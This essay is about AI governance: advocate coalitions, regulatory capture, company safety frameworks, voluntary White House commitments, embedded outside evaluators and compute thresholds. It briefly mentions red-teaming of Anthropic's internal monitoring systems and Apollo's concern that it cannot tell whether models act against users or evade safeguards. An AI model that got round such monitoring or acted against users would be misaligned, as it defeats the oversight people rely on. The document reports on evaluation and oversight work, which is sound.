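# How beliefs about government competence shape proposals for governing AI

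## What do the two groups of advocates want, and what does each tool ask of government?

AI governance is the set of laws, standards and public promises that constrain how companies build, sell and use AI systems. Legislatures and agencies write some of these rules, companies write others for themselves, and campaigners press both. Among the campaigners who want tighter rules, safety advocates worry mainly that the most capable systems will cause catastrophic harm, either through misuse or because people lose control of them. Consumer protection advocates worry mainly about harm to buyers, users and workers, and about the market power of the firms that sell AI. Civil liberties advocates worry mainly that governments and firms will erode rights such as privacy, free expression and due process.

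The advocates all want government to act, but they disagree about what it should do. Part of the disagreement seems to be less about AI than about whether public officials know enough, move fast enough and stay independent enough to make a given rule work.

### The advocates and where they overlap

The Future of Life Institute, Encode AI and the Center for AI Safety are prominent safety organisations. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by leading AI scientists and company executives, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) call the statement perhaps the most striking expression of concern about long-term risk.

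The consumer advocates are Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Consumer Federation of America. In June 2026 the federation joined more than 130 organisations in opposing the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill before Congress. The federation's *CFA Joins Letter* (2026) says they wanted "a strong federal floor" that states could build on, with no ceiling on state law. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter* accuses AI companies of sounding alarms in public while fighting safeguards. Public Citizen also states on its website that government should protect consumers and "be funded well enough to do so", which reflects a belief that a larger budget can make government competent.

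The digital rights group Fight for the Future and Defending Rights & Dissent are on the civil liberties side. Both signed a letter to Senate Majority Leader John Thune that the advertising watchdog Check My Ads published.

These camps share more members and demands than their labels suggest. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to Senate leaders from a coalition that included the Center for AI Safety's political arm, Encode AI, the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen. The letter described the risks from the most advanced systems as "catastrophic and plausibly existential", so two large consumer groups endorsed the safety advocates' central fear. The signatories asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that states could exceed. Four months earlier, Encode AI, the Future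 of Life Institute and Public Citizen had signed a letter that Tech Oversight (2026) published against preemption, in which a federal law overrides state AI laws. In November, Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) announced that the organisation and the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, had sued to stop five companies from developing systems that could spread bioweapons and cyberattacks.

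The civil liberties groups Fight for the Future and Defending Rights & Dissent did not sign the letter that ARI published, although Demand Progress Action signed both that letter and the one from Check My Ads. The missing signatures are weak evidence that these groups are further from ARI's position, since they may not have been asked to sign.

### Competence, willingness and trustworthiness

State competence is a government's ability to do a task well. It has several parts, and a government can have some without the others. Expertise is having staff who understand the technology. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that enforcement of the European Union's AI Act depends on expertise, and finds the shortage of skilled people especially acute for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Information means facts about a particular company and a particular model. To judge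 whether an unreleased system is dangerous, an official needs both its test results and the expertise to interpret them. Speed matters because AI changes faster than agencies usually write rules. Enforcement power is the legal authority and the money to make a company comply.

Attempts to grade governments tend to measure inputs. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) covers dedicated oversight bodies, earmarked funding, required technical, legal and ethical expertise, and formal coordination between agencies. A government could score well on all of these and still be slow.

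Willingness is whether a government wants to do the task. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national efforts, lists willingness to govern and implementation capacity separately but judges both from the same signs, such as budgets, inspections and corrective action. That is understandable, since nobody can observe a motive directly, but it means a missing budget line could be a sign that a government cannot act or that it would rather not.

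According to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), North Carolina's executive can set up inventories of AI systems and oversight teams on its own authority, but only the legislature can create public enforcement or a private right of action, which lets harmed people sue without waiting for a regulator. Two bills with enforcement provisions have stayed in committee, though legislators have not voted either down. One interviewee attributed slow progress to limited capacity, saying that some commitments would demand "too much effort and human capacity" from the people meant to carry them out. Growth politics and industry influence could also explain the stalled bills, and the study allows that all three factors may work together.

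A government might have expert staff, full information and strong powers and still be untrustworthy, using them against its critics or against companies out of favour. For people who worry about this, making the state more competent can make things worse. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026) counts selective enforcement among the dangers of laws written for one technology, and values general law partly because it covers people whether or not politicians favour them.

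So the complaint that government cannot handle AI can mean three different things. Critics who mean that officials are ignorant should want government to hire experts, those who mean that officials are reluctant to act should want a duty that courts can enforce, and those who mean that officials are dangerous should want limits on their power.

### Capture

Even an able and willing government can be subject to regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators are steered towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. The modern idea owes most to the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, in general, an industry acquires its own regulation and regulators design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit.

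Stigler's reasoning starts from the state's power to coerce, which an industry can seek to use for its own benefit. An industry might ask for cash, but new firms would enter and claim a share, so control over who may enter is more valuable. From its creation in 1938 until Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new trunk airline start, and federal deposit insurers had used their powers to cut the rate of entry into banking by 60 percent. Licensing also restricts entry, because practising without a licence is a crime. Voters put up with this because each of them loses little from any one rule and would need time to learn about it, while the industry stands to gain a great deal and so organises to get it.

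Stigler hedged more than his reputation suggests. He accepted that some regulation burdens industry and that large industries do not always get what they want, and he described his statistical results on occupational licensing as not robust. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, and that his evidence also fits an explanation more charitable to regulators. He had found that states with longer railway hauls allowed heavier trucks, and he inferred that railways were suppressing trucks where the two competed. But thinly populated states would have long hauls anyway, and they might allow heavier trucks because the trucks endanger fewer people there.

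Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, added the part of the theory that bears most directly on advocates. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) observed that laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays had two sets of supporters. Baptists, who wanted less drinking, made the moral case in public, and bootleggers profited because their legal competitors were shut for the day. A later essay, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, argued that social regulation lasts when both kinds of supporter demand it, and that the bootleggers care about the details. They would back a ban on Sunday sales but never a ban on Sunday drinking. His best case is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required costly scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, including plants that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups and the producers of dirty coal celebrated.

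This model is awkward for the Baptists because it applies even if they are sincere. R Street, a free-market think tank, has cast AI safety advocates in this role, as honest campaigners whose fears help large AI companies justify rules that hurt smaller rivals. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that lawyers, the healthcare industry and other established interests threatened by AI could also capture a central AI regulator.

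A weaker form of capture can occur when an agency knows less than the firm it regulates, even if nobody buys favours. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017) models a legislature that must decide whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm knows what different policies would do, and the agency can learn only by watching how the firm regulates itself. As the subject grows more complex, outcomes move closer to what the firm prefers. When the agency's goals differ from the firm's, the firm also puts less effort into regulating itself, because it fears that the agency will use what it learns against the firm. The public therefore loses through both the rules and the firm's weaker precautions. How far this happens in AI is an empirical question. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, found little sign that public comments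 alone produce it.

It is debatable whether this kind of dependence counts as capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) reserve the word for cases where an industry intends and works for a shift away from the public interest. They ask anyone alleging capture to define the public interest, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry's action plausibly caused the move. Showing that the industry benefited is not enough, whereas Stigler was willing to infer a law's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regime, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but it still does more good than harm. An advocate who expects strong capture therefore has reason to avoid creating an agency, while one who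 expects weak capture has reason to create an agency and protect it from industry influence.

### What the tools demand

Even the lightest tool requires government to do something. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that in September 2026 more than two dozen organisations were urging the White House only to publish its voluntary AI security framework. Other tools ask much more of government, though not always where one would expect.

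| Tool | What it is | What the state must know | What the state must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | A company's public promise about its conduct, with no legal penalty for breaking it | Enough to notice a broken promise | Bring companies together and publish what they promise |
| Compute threshold | An amount of computation used in training, above which a model falls under a rule | How much computation each developer used | Check the figures and revise the number as methods change |
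| Disclosure | A duty to report safety plans, test results or incidents | Whether a report is true and whether its contents are adequate | Read the reports, ask questions, punish false ones |
| Licensing | Government permission before a company trains or releases a model | Whether a particular model is safe enough, before anyone has used it widely | Decide quickly, refuse powerful firms, defend refusals in court |
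| Private audit | An independent body's check of a developer against a standard | Which auditors are rigorous and which are lenient | Approve auditors and remove bad ones |
| Liability | A company's legal duty to pay for harm it causes | Little in advance; afterwards, who caused what | Run courts that can weigh technical evidence |
| Bright-line rule | A simple prohibition or duty | Whether the forbidden act took place | Draw the line sensibly once, then detect and punish breaches |
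| Private right of action | A right of harmed people to sue without waiting for a regulator | Almost nothing at agency level, since claimants gather the evidence | Pass the statute and keep the courts open |
| Treaty body | An international organisation that sets or checks rules for states | What developers in other countries are doing | Negotiate, admit inspectors, respond when another state cheats |

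Under disclosure rules, companies write the reports and the state receives them. The apparently small burden on the state may be part of disclosure's appeal. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes how California, New York and Illinois have all built their laws on frontier models, those at or near the limit of current capability, around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. But a report closes the information gap only for a reader who can understand it. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) compares this to Basel II, the international banking rules under which large banks disclosed their internal models of risk. The banks complied, but regulators lacked the technical skill to tell whether the models worked as the banks said, and this weakness became apparent only in the financial crisis of 2008. If companies must publish their reports, outside researchers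 and journalists can do some of the reading, so the state needs less expertise of its own. If the reports go to an agency in confidence, the state needs almost as much expertise as it would for licensing, but has no power to refuse permission.

Liability shifts the burden from officials, who would not have to forecast anything, to the person who was hurt. Dickinson argues that legislatures and agencies cannot gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge that good technology rules would require. He says they do not need to, because the ordinary law of fraud, contract and injury already applies to AI and judges can extend it case by case. But as Yandle noted of pollution, proving damages under common law, the law that judges make, is harder than suing over a technical breach of a statute. He also thought it harder for an industry to use common law to form a cartel, which is an advantage for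 anyone who fears capture. The problem for safety advocates is that courts normally act after the harm, and a large enough catastrophe could leave no company able to pay. Public Citizen and its partners filed a lawsuit in November to get a court to act beforehand, which would require judges to assess a danger that has not yet materialised, much as a licensing agency would have to.

### The causal claim

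If tools differ this much in what they require, beliefs about government should affect which ones people choose. Someone who thinks officials lack expertise should lean towards courts, auditors or simple prohibitions, and someone who thinks more funding can fix the shortage should be more willing to ask for an agency. There is a precedent in banking. According to *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013), reformers after the financial crisis split between breaking up the large banks, leaving the industry's structure to the market, and giving regulators more capacity and power. They may have disagreed about how well a regulator could ever supervise a complicated bank, but they could equally have disagreed about the banks themselves.

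The same doubt applies to AI, and several kinds of evidence would count against the claim that beliefs about government competence cause advocates to choose particular tools. First, people who share a belief about government might still choose different tools. There is already some evidence of this. Dickinson and R Street agree that regulators know too little about AI, but he turns to judges while the think tank turns to insurers and private standards bodies. Their shared belief leads both to reject a new agency but doesn't determine what they propose instead. Second, advocates might change tools without changing their minds about government, for instance by asking for voluntary promises when a legislature is hostile and for statutes once it is more receptive. That would suggest they were responding to political openings. Third, if advocates with money or jobs from AI companies preferred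 lighter tools whatever they thought of government, industry ties would be the better explanation. Finally, if a group began making arguments about competence only after it had settled on its tool, those arguments would look like justification rather than cause.

The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that the two groups propose different tools because they fear different harms. Safety advocates and consumer protection advocates differ by definition in what they fear most, so a difference in their tools cannot by itself show that beliefs about government shaped their proposals. A person who fears a single irreversible disaster has reason to want control before release even if she thinks poorly of the agency that would exercise it. Better evidence comes from comparing people within each group who fear the same harm but rate the same government differently, and from checking whether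 advocates change what they ask of the state when they gain or lose confidence in it.

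## Why did safety advocates first work through the AI companies?

Safety advocates argued among themselves about what to expect from governments before most of them asked for legislation, and some of those arguments survive in essays and forum posts from 2020 to 2022. Most of the writers shared the fear that advanced AI could kill everyone, so their disagreements about governments probably didn't come from different fears.

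### What they thought of governments

Katja Grace, a researcher at the group AI Impacts, spent months in 2022 talking to people about slowing AI down. Her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists ten reasons they gave for not trying. Only one of the ten, that regulators know too little about advanced AI to regulate it well, is about officials' expertise. Others were that coordinating the whole world is close to impossible, that restraint would hand the lead to more reckless companies or countries, and that the people building AI were friends of the safety community whose goodwill was worth keeping. Grace also quotes the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected regulation to fail for lack of will, because politicians, voters and businesses all like what technology brings.

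The pessimists could cite the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. Victoria Krakovna, another safety researcher, asked in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) whether institutions would cope if advanced AI arrived gradually. Governments had the earlier SARS epidemic to learn from and clear warnings by February 2020, yet many wasted a month when they could have stocked up on protective equipment and tests. She concluded that a gradual arrival might not be much safer than a sudden one unless institutions became more competent, though she labelled the post "fairly speculative". Few of these writers come closer to complaining that governments are too slow. One objection is that most institutions acted within about two months, which was slow for a virus but might be quick enough for a technology that develops over years.

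Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was more pessimistic. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) recalled telling people in early 2021 to treat pandemic policy as "a practice-run for AI". His test case was gain-of-function research, experiments that can make viruses more dangerous. It had few defenders and little money behind it, and a pandemic had just killed millions, yet by his account campaigners against it had achieved "approximately nothing". He reasoned that if governments would not ban this research even then, they would not restrain AI, which has enormous commercial interests behind it.

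This may not have been a failure of competence. One commenter on the post said that $30 billion for pandemic preparedness had dropped out of President Biden's spending plans, and thought the White House could have pressed Congress harder if it had wanted to. By this account, officials knew what to buy but lost the money to competing interests. Other commenters rejected the pessimism. One, who had worked on policy in Britain during the pandemic, had found it easy to influence government and was disappointed that more people weren't trying. Another listed threats that governments had handled sensibly or at least forcefully, including the Y2K computer bug, unsecured Soviet weapons, which an American programme worked to secure, and asteroids, which governments track. A defender of Soares replied that AI was harder than any of these.

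The evidence is a few posts by people in overlapping circles. The posts show that pessimism about government existed and that people argued over it, but not how common it was. Grace warns that she had only "a one-person window" into a large community and that things might look different in Washington. Some policy researchers were already proposing that governments themselves monitor AI development.

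### Grace's case against the pessimists

Grace answered the worry about ignorant regulators under the heading "Obstruction doesn't need discernment". A car or a country can go wrong in many more ways than it can go right, so a person can mess one up without understanding it. Likewise, regulators who understand little about AI can still slow the whole field down, as regulators of other fields often do by accident.

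If she is right, a government needs little expertise to slow AI research in general, but a great deal to pick out the dangerous models and let the rest through. Advocates who wanted only the dangerous models stopped had a reason to go to the companies, where the expertise was. The weak point in her argument is that clumsy rules might hold back careful developers more than careless ones, and she only tentatively expects that progress would slow overall.

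On coordination, she used a small game. Two players each hold ten units and decide whether to build powerful AI, which costs one unit. If anyone builds, there is an even chance that both lose everything. If they survive, a lone builder takes the other player's ten units, and two builders take nothing from each other. The expected results are:

| | The other player builds | The other player holds back |
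|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best by copying the other. In an ordinary arms race, with no chance of disaster, building would be the better choice whatever the other side did. Grace acknowledges that the numbers are invented, but the game still shows that mutual restraint can be stable without a world government to enforce it. This stability requires each side to believe in the danger and know what the other is doing, and pessimists doubted that these conditions would hold.

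### How a company safety framework works

Among other measures, Grace suggested that AI labs agree on specific precautions, such as closer vetting or a complete stop to a line of research, for well-defined future situations. She modeled this on the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on limits to their own genetic experiments. The safety frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing in late 2023 work roughly this way.

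A company first names a capability that could cause severe harm, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or automating AI research. It then sets a threshold, the level at which the capability would become seriously dangerous, and chooses tests to show whether a model is near it. Because the tests are imprecise, the company may also set an early warning level below the threshold. Finally, it promises what it will do if a model reaches the threshold. It might tighten security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy), restrict who can use the model, or halt training or release until safeguards are ready.

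A company's safety framework can work without government officials understanding it, which appeals to people who think officials wouldn't understand it. But under such a framework, a company employee decides whether a model has reached the threshold.

Anthropic's report of August 2026 is a good example of the difficulty, because the estimates were so close to a threshold that the outcome depended on who was judging. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version, in which the central estimate was just below two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks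 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### The promises made to governments

In July 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, to share information about risks with governments and each other, to protect model weights, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to help people identify AI-generated content, to report publicly on what their models could do, to study risks to society, and to use AI on problems such as climate change. The July 2023 text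 covered only models more powerful than any then released, so it did not cover GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made further promises to governments, this time about frameworks. They agreed to publish thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Under the softer wording on outside checks, companies should consider, "as appropriate", the results of evaluations, including those by independent evaluators and their home governments. A commenter on the forum post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* quoted this passage with disappointment.

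### Stopgap, rehearsal or substitute

People accepted these promises for different reasons, and the reasons imply different attitudes to later law.

Some saw the companies' voluntary commitments as a stopgap. In the White House text, the companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. A commenter from SecureBio, a group that tests models for biological risks, also saw them this way. Commenting on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, they wrote that it would be great if the US government required companies to give groups like theirs access to models before release. Without a mandate, the commenter supposed, it was up to each company.

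Others see voluntary practice as a way for companies and evaluators to work out methods that a law can later require. Anthropic now takes this position on outside evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support these evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

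The third justification is that companies can substitute for an incapable state. The commenter who defended Soares put this most clearly, summarising his view as placing less hope in governments and more in corporations, because the best companies were much closer to being able to handle the problem. Another commenter imagined a frightening incident that led the top labs to slow down without any change in policy, which might give safety researchers a couple more years. Grace came near this position when she guessed that convincing the ten most relevant lab leaders would achieve a decent slowdown. But she also thought ignorant regulators could slow AI, so she was not drawn to the companies by a low opinion of the state.

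Only the last of these justifications depends on believing that government is incapable. Someone who thinks well of the state can still work with companies as a stopgap, and treating that work as a rehearsal makes sense only if the state can eventually take over. So an advocate's work with companies is poor evidence of what she believes about government. She may have chosen them because she had friends there, or because they were building the systems and could change course without waiting for a vote.

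### Did the companies keep their word?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that kept the original wording, and applied them to all 16 companies. A company earned a point if its own public documents through 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

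The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 76.7, and Apple scored lowest at 13.3. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safety of advanced AI, averaged 74.4 percent, against 40.7 for the other companies. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, against 44.6 for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' existing business practices were already closer to what they promised, in which case the scores partly measure what companies would have done anyway.

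The companies did worst on their commitment to protect model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The study's abstract gives an average of 17 percent and its results section gives 22.9 percent, but only the lower figure is possible given the company scores it reports. Some of the companies that scored zero hardly develop models, so the commitment may never have suited them.

One of the lowest scores was for sharing information with government, the promise that could have done most to narrow the gap between what companies and officials knew. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. All 16 companies belonged to the institute's consortium, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that they gave the government non-public information through it. By contrast, every company reported its models' capabilities,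 which also helps to advertise them.

These numbers measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that protected its weights well but didn't say so would score zero, and secrecy about security can be sensible. But the scoring was generous in some ways. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the commitments, which were vague and included no way to check them, and they recommend that future promises specify what would count as proof.

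The journalist Melissa Heikkilä found much the same in an earlier check for *MIT Technology Review*, a year after the first signing. She asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues report that she found the companies had made more progress on attacking their own models and on watermarking than on sharing information and public reporting.

### Evaluators inside the companies

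Those scores stop at the end of 2024. Since then, some outsiders have seen more than public documents. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The same year, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

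The arrangements became closer that autumn. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Outsiders would therefore see the evidence and publish their conclusions. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators similar access to his company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

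The assessors, Apollo Research and Transluce, give the fullest terms for OpenAI's programme in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further conditions that Apollo disclosed.

| Assessor and company | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, who can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do | Anthropic cannot veto findings. It can require redactions within set categories, and it decides what falls into them |
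| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models. OpenAI approves the staff | OpenAI may request redactions. Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a board committee receives the full report |

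Both companies let assessors reveal that redactions affected their conclusions, which matters because the redactions can be large. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but readers, including government officials who have only the public version, must take METR's word for the conclusions.

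OpenAI's programme fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that when an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December Apollo was warning the limits might leave it unable to determine whether OpenAI's models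 can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them.

Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, thinks people should be glad that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but also clear that it broke the stronger promise. Both points seem right, and the lack of compulsion helps to explain the broken promise. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but bank examiners act for a regulator with legal powers. METR and Apollo work by the companies' permission, and if a company narrows the terms, they can publicise the fact or leave.

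### Do promises keep law away?

Critics object that voluntary promises make regulation less likely, because legislators who hear that companies are already testing their models have a reason to move on to other issues. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. Many consumer protection advocates go further, and the Zero Trust framework, a set of principles from three advocacy groups, rejects self-regulation altogether. The White House commitments give some support to the objection that promises make regulation less likely. The companies offered them as an interim measure until regulation, and more than three years later Congress has not passed a law to replace them.

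Defenders of working through the companies can reply that promises have also led to law, since companies were writing safety frameworks voluntarily before California, New York and Illinois required them. Embedded evaluation may also create pressure for regulation. NPR reports that after METR published its findings on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, some people in the field called for new regulation of AI systems that build their successors. METR could not have produced those findings without access that Anthropic chose to give. Transluce says that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of oversight.

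Neither side can show what would have happened without the promises. Congress might have passed nothing anyway, and the states might have legislated sooner or more strictly. The promises do seem to have influenced the state laws. A law can require a company to publish and follow a safety framework but still let it choose its own thresholds and judge its own tests. Someone who accepted frameworks as a stopgap should be dissatisfied with such a law, while someone who doubts that officials could set better thresholds might think it about right.

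## Why did computing power become the trigger for regulation?

Under a company's safety framework, the company judges which of its own models are dangerous. A government that makes its own rules has to say which models the rules cover, and few governments could test every model for danger. Officials in Brussels, Washington and Sacramento all turned to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An official can use that number without knowing much about AI.

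### How to count it

A model contains parameters, numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in about six operations. The prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more. This gives the standard estimate:

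training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the 10^25 threshold at which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties, but below the 10^26 threshold in the executive order that President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The European Commission's examples fit the formula. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, for which the Commission gives 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

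A second estimate comes from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by their speed and by how long they ran, then adjusts for time below full speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Training the 400-billion-parameter model in a week would take about 190,000 of these chips at full speed, and more in practice. An official who doubts a developer's figure can compare it with the records of whoever owns the chips.

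### The numbers in law

| Rule | Threshold, in operations | Main duties above it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23, as a guide | Keep technical documents, adopt a copyright policy, summarise the training data | In force |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
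| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training plans, security and safety tests | Revoked |

California's transparency law, in force since January 2026, also uses 10^26. The EU threshold is ten times lower than the American one because the two had different targets. The American threshold was for models that nobody had built yet, and in mid-2024 no company had officially reported a model above it. The EU threshold already covered a few models by then, including, by most estimates, GPT-4.

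The lower biological threshold had less research behind it. Heim and Koessler were unsure it made sense, because specialised biological tools need roughly a hundred times less compute than general models, so a rule could cover many laboratories. Researchers also knew much less about whether more compute made such tools more capable.

### Why the measure suits a regulator with little expertise

Heim and Koessler, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford, give six reasons for using training compute as the trigger. It rises with a model's capabilities, and so roughly with its risks. It takes little effort to calculate. A developer using a given method can't cut it without making the model weaker. Companies know it before training starts, since they plan expensive runs carefully. Cloud providers can confirm it without seeing how the model works. And because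 compute costs money, a high threshold spares small firms. At 2024 prices, they estimate that the computing for a final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, on optimistic assumptions about rental prices.

Officials would find the alternatives harder to apply. A regulator could set the trigger at a dangerous capability, such as skill at hacking, but small changes in the wording of a test question can alter the result, and a company can choose the tests that suit it. Heim and Koessler add that regulators may lack the expertise to verify such results and that there is no mature industry of outside testers to do it for them. Partly for the same reason, they advised regulators against using "effective compute", which adjusts the raw count for better training methods.

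The case for using compute as the trigger rests partly on a low opinion of regulators' expertise. Timing is another reason, because even a highly skilled regulator cannot test a model that doesn't exist yet. Anyone who wants precautions in place before training starts needs a measure that is available by then.

Whether people favor a compute threshold also depends on which harm they fear. Heim and Koessler say that most AI rules should not depend on training compute. Discrimination in hiring depends on how an employer uses a system, and breaches of copyright or privacy can come from a model of any size. A consumer advocate worried about a biased hiring tool would gain little from a compute threshold, whether or not she trusted the government.

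### A filter and not a measure of risk

Models trained with more compute tend to have lower prediction error, models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risks. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because each of these steps holds only loosely. A model's danger also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

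They therefore want to use compute to identify which models deserve attention, and closer testing to determine what safeguards those models need. Cruder measures should trigger duties that are less burdensome and easier to reverse. An operation count can be enough to require a developer to notify the government, but it should not be enough to ban a release. A developer might have to secure a large model as a precaution, but could relax the security once tests show that the model is harmless. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, although some of these platforms may do little harm.

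*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) places two more kinds of threshold after this filter. Company safety frameworks already use the first kind, capability thresholds. The second kind, risk thresholds, directly set how much harm is acceptable. American aviation rules, for example, allow failures that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once per billion flight-hours. Nobody can estimate the risks of AI nearly as well, so the paper recommends relying mainly on capability thresholds for now.

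The computing threshold still leaves much to officials' judgment. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and officials must accept or reject the argument. They can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

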